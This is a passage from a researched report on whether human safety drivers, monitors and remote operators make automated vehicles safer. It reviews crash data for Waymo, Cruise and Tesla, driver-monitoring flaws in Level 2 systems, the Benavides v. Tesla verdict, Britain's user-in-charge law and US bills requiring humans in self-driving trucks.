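One of those problems is that reporting rules differed. Companies had to tell NHTSA about every contact involving a driverless car, however slight, whereas an Uber driver could scrape a bumper without reporting it. Two other estimates for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which Cruise used as its benchmark, were 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that the study combining them counted some crashes twice. Even so, the highest estimate of the human crash rate is more than three times the lowest, and against the higher estimates Cruise looks only somewhat worse than a human driver.

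Driverless cars also drove more at night, when there are fewer other road users to hit, while Uber's drivers worked around the clock. About half of the supervised cars were stopped when the crash happened. A safety driver in a stopped car can do very little to prevent someone from running into the back of it, so the total number of crashes would barely change even if safety drivers were catching most of the software's mistakes.

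Comparing each company's crash rates with and without safety drivers removes one of these difficulties. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) lists crashes and test miles for each developer in California from 2015 to 2019, when nearly all of this testing had a safety driver on board. Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise had 67. Each rate is close to that company's later driverless rate in San Francisco, and the fourfold gap between the companies existed before either removed its safety drivers.

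This makes it less likely that Cruise's high rate came from having no safety driver. Safety drivers may still have prevented crashes. The software was improving, so drivers may have been catching errors in 2018 that the cars no longer made in 2023, which would leave the crash rate flat. The roads also differed, since Waymo did much of its early testing in the suburbs of Silicon Valley.

### What the takeovers show

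The takeovers should be better evidence. Chen and Shladover misread a study by Song and colleagues when they write that it found 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If that were true, it would be the strongest evidence in this debate that safety drivers prevent crashes.

Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes in which the car had been driving itself until the impact or until a disengagement shortly before it. Forty-one included a disengagement, and in 68% of those, the collision was the next event, with no time for anyone to do anything else. The sample includes only crashes, so this figure describes failed takeovers and can't show how many succeeded.

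The 41 cases still indicate why drivers disengaged the system. Nineteen of the disengagements were precautions by the driver and 16 were responses to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned tests and one was a driver's mistake. None followed a hardware or software fault. In 32 cases another road user then ran into the automated car, often after it had slowed down. Some of those takeovers may have made matters worse, for instance if the driver braked unexpectedly in front of another car, but the crash reports don't give enough detail to tell.

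If most takeovers responded to real danger, successful ones must have been far more common than failed ones. Song and colleagues cite an earlier count, covering 2014 to 2017, in which one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. The number of crashes drivers prevented depends on how many of the other 177 disengagements were dangerous. If one takeover in ten would have ended in a crash had the driver done nothing, drivers would have prevented about 17 crashes for each one that occurred. If the share was one in a hundred, they would have prevented fewer than one.

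California's disengagement reports give the date, place and cause of each takeover, but not what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. A company can estimate this by replaying each takeover in a simulator with the driver's input removed, and a regulator could ask for the results. They would show roughly how many takeovers prevented a crash, although the estimate would depend on the company's own model of how other road users behave.

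Drivers responded quickly when the car warned them. In the studies that Song and colleagues review, drivers took control an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after an alert, somewhat faster than the 1.13 seconds an ordinary motorist takes to brake. Responding to an alert is the easy part of the job, because the car has already detected the problem. According to the same studies, the delay will probably grow as drivers come to trust the car.

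### Waymo's driverless record

Much more driverless mileage is available now, nearly all of it Waymo's. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released the most careful independent study of it so far. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, using only crashes of a kind that people normally report to the police.

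The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases where this didn't happen. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%.

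Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so a crash rate can be calculated only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles. The figures for human drivers come from state crash databases and federal mileage estimates. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
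|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The Austin result is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

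The researchers had to judge what a reasonable person would report, often from descriptions that were vague or partly blacked out. They counted every unclear case against Waymo, which makes the result more cautious. The areas also don't match perfectly, because Waymo's San Francisco cars stayed mostly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other places around the bay. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure, which is a benefit of driverless cars but isn't evidence of how well they drive.

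Fifty million miles is also too few to compare death rates. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

The study compares driverless cars with human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. It does not compare them with supervised automated cars, so it doesn't show whether Waymo would have had fewer crashes with a safety driver on board. It does show that a good enough system can crash less often than ordinary drivers even when nobody is in the seat, which removes one common argument for keeping someone there. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limits the claim to driverless cars "on a limited scale" and warns that the federal data are too poor for regulators to monitor a large expansion.

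The results also give a rough estimate of how much a safety driver would have to do. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or one every 5 million miles. A full-time safety driver who averaged 15 mph would cover about 30,000 miles a year and would meet such a crash once in roughly 170 years. A good driver might also avoid some crashes that other people cause, and near misses would give the driver a little practice. Even so, the signal to intervene would be far rarer than any in the vigilance experiments, and a few needless emergency stops over a career could cancel out the benefit of having a safety driver.

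There is some sign that safety drivers helped. Teoh and colleagues don't compare supervised and driverless crashes, but subtracting the driverless crashes from each company's total in their tables gives the supervised ones. The researchers judged Waymo's car a likely or possible main contributor in none of its 25 police-reportable crashes with a safety driver and in 10 of its 64 without one. If supervision made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across all companies, the Level 4 car was a likely or possible main contributor in 4 of 53 crashes with a safety driver and 19 of 105 without.

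We would expect this pattern if safety drivers were catching the car's own errors but could do little about other people's. The numbers are tiny, though, and nobody outside the companies knows how many supervised miles they cover. Other road users may have hit the supervised cars more often, which would lower the share of crashes that were the supervised cars' fault even if safety drivers prevented none.

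Waymo has since grown, and by August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million autonomous miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The NTSB has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Tesla from monitors to the Cybercab

Tesla removed people from its robotaxis much faster, and mostly in states with fewer restrictions than California. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes the service's opening in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. These observers were safety monitors, not safety drivers. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, an account of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, gives more than 250,000 miles in Austin "without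 anyone in the driver's seat", so the monitors rode on the passenger side.

Someone in the front passenger seat has no pedals and can reach the steering wheel only by leaning across, so a monitor there could do little unless Tesla provided another way to stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars had covered a million miles with a human in the driver's seat. Motorhead (2026) notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla, unlike Waymo, can't offer paid driverless rides in California. The difference in seating was therefore probably due more to state rules than to any difference in how well the software drove.

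Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. In April it started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). On 3 September it put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin.

| Stage | Known mileage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on board, from June 2025 | More than 250,000 in Austin by October 2025 | 19 |
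| No monitor, from January 2026 | Nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 | 24 |
| Cybercab, from September 2026 | No separate figure | 8 in the first two months |

The first two crash counts come from Motorhead, a Tesla critic who tallied the company's filings with NHTSA. The third, which may overlap with the second, comes from the news site Electrek, as cited in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

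Tesla's own account is more favorable. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's head of AI said in July 2026 that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counted at least six crashes involving that fleet by the end of June, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable".

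The labels critics use also need careful reading. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a September 2026 incident in Dallas that Tesla had to report as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders said they had sought medical care.

Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles, citing a rise from three driverless crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was growing very fast. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that it reached that total in early September, six weeks after the 380,000-mile figure. On these numbers, the driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly their first half a million miles and 15 in the next million and a half. If anything,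 the crash rate per mile seems to have halved, though counts this small could easily mislead.

Tesla's robotaxis probably crashed more often per mile with a safety monitor than without one. The driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles. The monitored cars had 19 crashes, so they would have needed to drive about 1.6 million miles to match that rate, but the Austin fleet drove little more than 250,000 miles in the first four months. Older software is the most likely reason for the higher crash rate, which might have been higher still without the monitors. Tesla could show whether the monitors prevented crashes by publishing miles and crashes for cars with and without them in the same city and the same months.

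Tesla's rate of 12 crashes per million miles is not directly comparable to the 1.28 that IIHS found for Waymo. IIHS counted only crashes that an ordinary person would report, while the Tesla figure includes every crash the company had to report.

The Cybercab has no operator's seat, so Tesla cannot choose to put a safety driver in one. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the car lacks a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator and mirrors. An employee could still ride along, but could not take over in the ordinary way. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, particularly how far Tesla had relied on treating some of them as inapplicable.

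It is unclear whether eight crashes in two months is a lot, because the report does not include the distance driven or who was at fault. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had together driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that the company did not make clear whether that total includes supervised driving.

### Remote operators and the Cruise dragging

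A driverless car is usually still supported by people in an office. The SAE standard distinguishes two kinds of support. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, for example on how to get round a blocked lane, and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network connection. Waymo uses remote assistance. Tesla uses both, and Motorhead found five crash reports in which the remote driver was in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the person took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one Tesla filing is formally labelled a remote operator collision. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox contain no such case.

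Those five crashes show the main limit of remote assistance. The operator generally joins in after the car has stopped or asked for help, which helps when the car is stuck but is nearly useless when it is about to hit somebody. At 30 mph a car travels 44 feet every second, and the operator has to receive the images, interpret them and send a command back. The operator also can't rescue a car that hasn't detected a problem.

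Remote operation also makes the crash record harder to interpret. Tesla marked its automated system as engaged in all five reports, and in two of them it omitted the remote operator from the field for who was driving. Anyone counting crashes from the database would attribute a human's mistakes to the software. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who or what was in control immediately before the impact, and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

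A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what can go wrong when nobody is in the car. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the impact as a side-on collision and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and probably injuring her further.

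A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, since the woman landed in front of the car with very little warning, but could have prevented the dragging. Anyone behind the wheel would have seen or felt the car hit a person and would very likely have kept a foot on the brake. This would not have required sustained attention or a fine judgement about whether the software was about to correct itself, because the impact would have alerted even a bored operator. A monitor without a brake would also have known that something terrible had happened, but could have helped only with some other means of holding the car still. A remote assistant would have had to work out from the car's cameras that a person was underneath it before the car moved.

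So a person on board can be more useful just after a crash than just before one. They can look under the car, talk to the injured and call an ambulance. It is doubtful that this justifies an employee in every robotaxi, since it would rarely matter. An automatic safeguard could meet the most urgent need by keeping the car stationary after any contact with a person until a human has checked the scene. It would have to detect the contact correctly, which Cruise's software failed to do, so it would need to treat uncertain impacts as serious.

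Cruise stopped all driverless operations that same month. It had no operator to blame, and NHTSA later pursued the company for failing to report the crash fully, whereas in Tempe only the safety driver was convicted. Teoh and colleagues observe that the Uber and Cruise crashes each damaged public confidence enough to shut down a programme. Only Uber's car had someone in the driver's seat, and that seems to have given the public little lasting reassurance once people learned what had happened.

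## Drivers who must supervise driver-assistance systems

Private car owners now do a version of the safety driver's job, but without training, pay or an employer who might check the recordings. Their cars have Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise or General Motors' Super Cruise. The car does most of the driving, but the owner must supervise it and is responsible for the result.

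The NTSB examined Ford's BlueCruise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On most roads with lane markings, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and the car can hold speeds up to 113 mph. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, they can let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph. Ford's manual makes the driver responsible for watching the road the whole time. It doesn't mention that above 65 mph, the cruise control will not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving.

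Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake road signs and bridges for stopped cars, and unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber had delayed emergency braking in its test cars for a similar reason. Both companies relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with hazards that their software handled badly, and Ford's manual did not describe this one to customers.

Car makers haven't always encouraged owners to take their supervisory role seriously. Tesla told viewers of one video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The footage later turned out to be staged. In a survey the NTSB cites, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating a Level 2 car as fully self-driving.

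### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested whether ordinary people can supervise a driver-assistance system. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a car whose automation worked almost perfectly. After 30 uneventful minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

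The researchers' reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Neither measure prevented the crashes. A later analysis of the same drivers found that requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded, and that every driver who crashed had high trust in the car.

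These drivers had noticed the object but did not realize they needed to act. They expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. This differs from the lapses of attention that vigilance researchers study, and a camera that tracks a driver's gaze cannot detect it.

The 28% figure comes from 76 drivers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. It also may not carry over to public roads, because people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and some may have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for. Still, a fault that more than a quarter of well-instructed drivers failed to correct is serious.

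In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to brake or steer significantly later when supervising the automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard forced them to. These results match earlier takeover research. Research summarised in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) also found that drivers look around more and look less at the centre of the road when the automation is steering hands-free.

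Getting a driver to look back at the road is only part of the solution. Louw and colleagues (2016) used simulated fog and extra tasks to disengage 75 drivers from driving to different degrees, then asked them to pay attention to a developing event. The groups looked in different places at first, but those differences disappeared within a second, and the groups didn't differ in how often they crashed.

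A crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 closely resembled the test-track event. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was using hands-free BlueCruise at about 75 mph at night. The car ahead changed lanes abruptly to avoid a Honda stopped in the centre lane, and the Ford hit the Honda without braking, killing the Honda's driver.

Unlike the drivers on the test track, the Ford driver barely looked at the road. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen for about four seconds, probably at navigation directions, and at the road for one, in three glances. The NTSB concluded that he had enough opportunity to see and avoid the Honda. It listed his distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause, and the failure of Ford's systems to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

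### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

Level 2 could still make driving safer overall if it prevented more crashes than it caused. The best evidence comes from IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which collects claims from insurers of 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Those claims don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on, so thousands of claims for low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on motorways.

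Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tried to avoid this problem by using police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The Nissan results looked excellent at first. Automotive Fleet reports that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 44% fewer crashes from drifting out of the lane than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features.

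But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when there is another vehicle to follow. If the automation had prevented the crashes, the benefit should have appeared mainly on fast roads. Cicchino concluded that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality, Level 2 did not lower crash rates. The NTSB cites her conclusion that Level 2 is mainly a convenience.

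A likely reason is that simpler systems already prevent many of the same crashes. While the human is still driving, automatic emergency braking stops a car from running into the one ahead, and lane-departure prevention corrects a drift. Some evidence does favour Level 2. In a field study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than with manual driving in similar conditions. That suggests smoother driving, but hard braking is not a measure of crashes.

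Cicchino's study covers BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissans from 2017 to 2019, so it provides little evidence about today's hands-free systems. She also couldn't tell when drivers had the automation on, so she couldn't rule out that it prevented some crashes and caused about as many others. Her results don't support the claim that the automation makes cars safer, but they don't show that it makes them more dangerous either.

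Federal crash reports can't settle whether driver supervision makes these systems safer. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports on Level 2 cars, nearly 4,000 crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert, a critic of the company's reporting, accepts that Tesla owners probably also drive the most miles with such systems on. Tesla blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, which makes it very hard to judge what the automation or the driver did.

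Other companies may not hear about crashes involving their cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum.

### How cars monitor their drivers

Car makers mainly address inattention by having the car monitor the driver. Many early systems sensed only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal Autopilot crash that the NTSB investigated, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

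Drivers also learn to satisfy sensors that detect force on the wheel, and they can nudge the wheel without looking at the road. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* admitted to sometimes forgetting "to do the nudging" while on the phone or listening to music, until the car beeped and switched the automation off.

Newer systems use a camera pointed at the driver's face. On the Mach-E, it sits on the steering column and tracks where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

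At 75 mph a car covers about 550 feet in five seconds, more than twice the distance it needs for an emergency stop. Yet Ford's timing is strict by industry standards. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of 14 partial driving automation systems, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. To meet its requirement for attention reminders, a car had to give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, and add a third or begin slowing down before 20 seconds. Only Lexus's Teammate, Super Cruise and Ford's two systems met it, according to IIHS (2024). BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-facing camera. Even Lexus, the best performer, rated only "acceptable" overall, according to Hagerty's *IIHS*.

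The San Antonio crash exposed a flaw in how Ford's system measured attention. A 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart the five-second timer. The driver had received warnings 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash and had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the final five seconds, his quick glances at the road kept resetting the timer, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

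A week later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. When NTSB investigators had a test driver in the same position look straight at a phone, held upright and then sideways, the system classed his gaze as on the road every time.

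Engineers can fix both flaws. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives top marks only to cars that warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, or after shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Drivers must look at the road for two full seconds to restart the count. Under that rule, the San Antonio driver would probably have received another warning before the crash. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to create one.

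There is stronger evidence that monitoring changes where drivers look than that it prevents crashes. In the test-track experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Warnings are also so common that drivers may come to treat them as routine. CBT News reports that about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point locked them out for inattention. In one study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got an initial warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average.

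Giving drivers something to do may keep them engaged better than repeated reminders to pay attention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners whose cars differed in how they responded to small steering corrections.

| System, as surveyed | Hands on the wheel | When the driver steers slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Required | Stays on |
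| Ford BlueCruise | Optional in some conditions | Stays on |
| Tesla Autopilot | Required | Lane centring stops |
| GM Super Cruise | Optional in some conditions | Lane centring stops |

Owners of the two systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. These figures are self-reported, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. Some researchers would go further and have the person drive, with the computer taking over only when an eye tracker finds the driver distracted.

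Automatic emergency braking would help even when a driver notices nothing. A US standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require the system to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, day or night, and to at least apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. The lower speed would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

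BlueCruise, by contrast, lets drivers switch emergency braking off and keep using the automation. The NTSB has asked Ford to change this. Neither driver in the 2024 crashes had switched emergency braking off, but the sensors did not detect the danger with enough confidence to trigger it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was injured.

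McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's ability to slow itself. He settled separately with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports why Judge Beth Bloom let a jury hear the case. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, so he was not automatically solely responsible. Bloom also thought that owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

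The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because the car lacked three things:

- a geofence, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. The total award was $329 million, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. Of that, $200 million was punitive damages against Tesla and about $129 million was compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this share goes to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. With the punitive damages, Tesla owes about $243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has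 to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber argues that the verdict should be reversed because no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a crash caused by a man who was pressing the accelerator and not looking. It says the three missing features were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. It also argues that punishing a company for offering one safety feature without several others will discourage companies from offering any.

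The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

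The Chamber is probably right about braking for hazards beside the road, since Ford gave the same reason years later for limiting its own system. The Chamber's argument is weaker on the other two features. In 2017, two years before McGee's crash, the NTSB responded to the Williston crash by recommending that manufacturers of Level 2 cars limit the automation to suitable roads and find a better way than measuring steering force to tell whether drivers were engaged.

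Causation is the hardest issue. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so he might have hit the SUV in any car. The best reply is that if Autopilot had not been available on that road, he would have known he was the one driving and might not have looked for his phone. Nobody can measure what he would have done, so the jury had to decide how far to believe his account of what he expected from the car.

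In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The verdict in *Benavides* put much of the financial burden on the company but also found the driver at fault. If the verdict stands, manufacturers will find it harder to rely on a driver's promise to pay attention when they could have foreseen that drivers would break that promise.

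### Britain's user-in-charge

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they must act. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction. It builds on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend law reforms.

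The Law Commissions concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it. Driver assistance does not meet that test, so someone using Autopilot in Britain remains fully responsible as the driver. When an authorised self-driving feature is switched on, the person within reach of the controls becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving.

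This immunity follows from the definition, because it would be unfair to prosecute someone for not watching a car that the state has certified as safe without anyone watching. A user-in-charge must still respond if the car asks them to take over (a transition demand). The Law Commissions wanted the demand to be clear, to engage more than one of the senses, and to leave enough time for the person to understand the situation on the road. Someone who ignores it becomes legally responsible as a driver again. There is a specific defence for a person who takes over and faces a problem that the automation created.

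Under the Law Commissions' scheme, the user-in-charge has no duty to react unless the car issues a transition demand. The SAE standard expects the user of a Level 3 car to respond to some evident failures, such as a burst tyre, and German law expects a response in "obvious circumstances". The Law Commissions rejected both approaches. In their scheme, a car that relies on its user to notice a burst tyre should not qualify as self-driving.

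Despite this immunity, a user-in-charge must be qualified and fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance, parking and children's seat belts. The company that put the car forward for authorisation becomes responsible for the driving. The Law Commissions recommended that a regulator be able to fine that company or suspend the authorisation, and that companies and their senior managers face criminal charges for withholding safety information. They also proposed making it an offence to market driver assistance as "self-driving", or to mislead drivers into thinking they needn't monitor it.

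Giving the user-in-charge immunity avoids unfairly blaming someone for failing at a job that people do badly, but it makes safety depend on the car giving enough warning. A user-in-charge who has been reading for an hour will know less about the road than a Level 2 driver who has been half watching it. If the authorities certify a car too early, the immunity will protect its user from prosecution but won't reduce the danger to people in the car's path.

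The scheme is not yet in operation. The Act requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles that automated vehicles must meet before they can use the roads, and in June 2026 the Department for Transport was still preparing it. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses to a call for evidence that closed in September 2025. Of those who answered a question on how the government planned to use the principles before cars go on sale, 45% agreed with the plan and 23% disagreed, some because they thought it relied too much on manufacturers' own safety cases. Until the principles are in place and a car has been authorised under them, nobody can be a user-in-charge or have the immunity that comes with that role.

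## Proposals to keep a human in self-driving trucks

Britain's Act will free the user of a self-driving car from having to watch the road. In the United States, by contrast, truck drivers' unions want a trained person in every self-driving truck, even if its developer says the truck doesn't need one. Legislators in at least ten states have proposed bills to require this, and the governors of California and Colorado have vetoed four of them.

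### Bills and vetoes

Until 2026, California's DMV barred automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from public roads, with or without a person on board, because heavy vehicles do more damage in a collision. In January 2023, as the department began to consider lifting the ban, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, which would have stopped the DMV from letting these trucks drive without a person on board if it lifted the ban.

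Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Transportation wrote in *AB 316* (2023), an analysis of the bill, that the fundamental question was whether legislators should trust the DMV to decide when a truck could operate without a human. As reasons for doubt, they noted that driverless cars had stalled for hours, driven into a construction zone and had a crash that injured several people, yet the DMV had never suspended a deployment permit over how the cars performed. The DMV did suspend Cruise's permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

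AB 316 passed the Assembly by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that by then the bill required safety drivers for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023. His stated reason was that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate these trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*.

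A year later, Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill. In *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He also complained that the bill's backers had rejected several rounds of amendments from his office.

Aguiar-Curry's third attempt, AB 33, covered only commercial deliveries. It passed the Assembly 57–7 (Office of Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025), but a senator had it moved to the inactive file that September (LegiScan, *CA AB33*).

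Bills elsewhere differ in what they require of the person. Most of the details below come from Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). The details for Massachusetts come from Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025).

| Bill | Vehicles covered | What it asks of the person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
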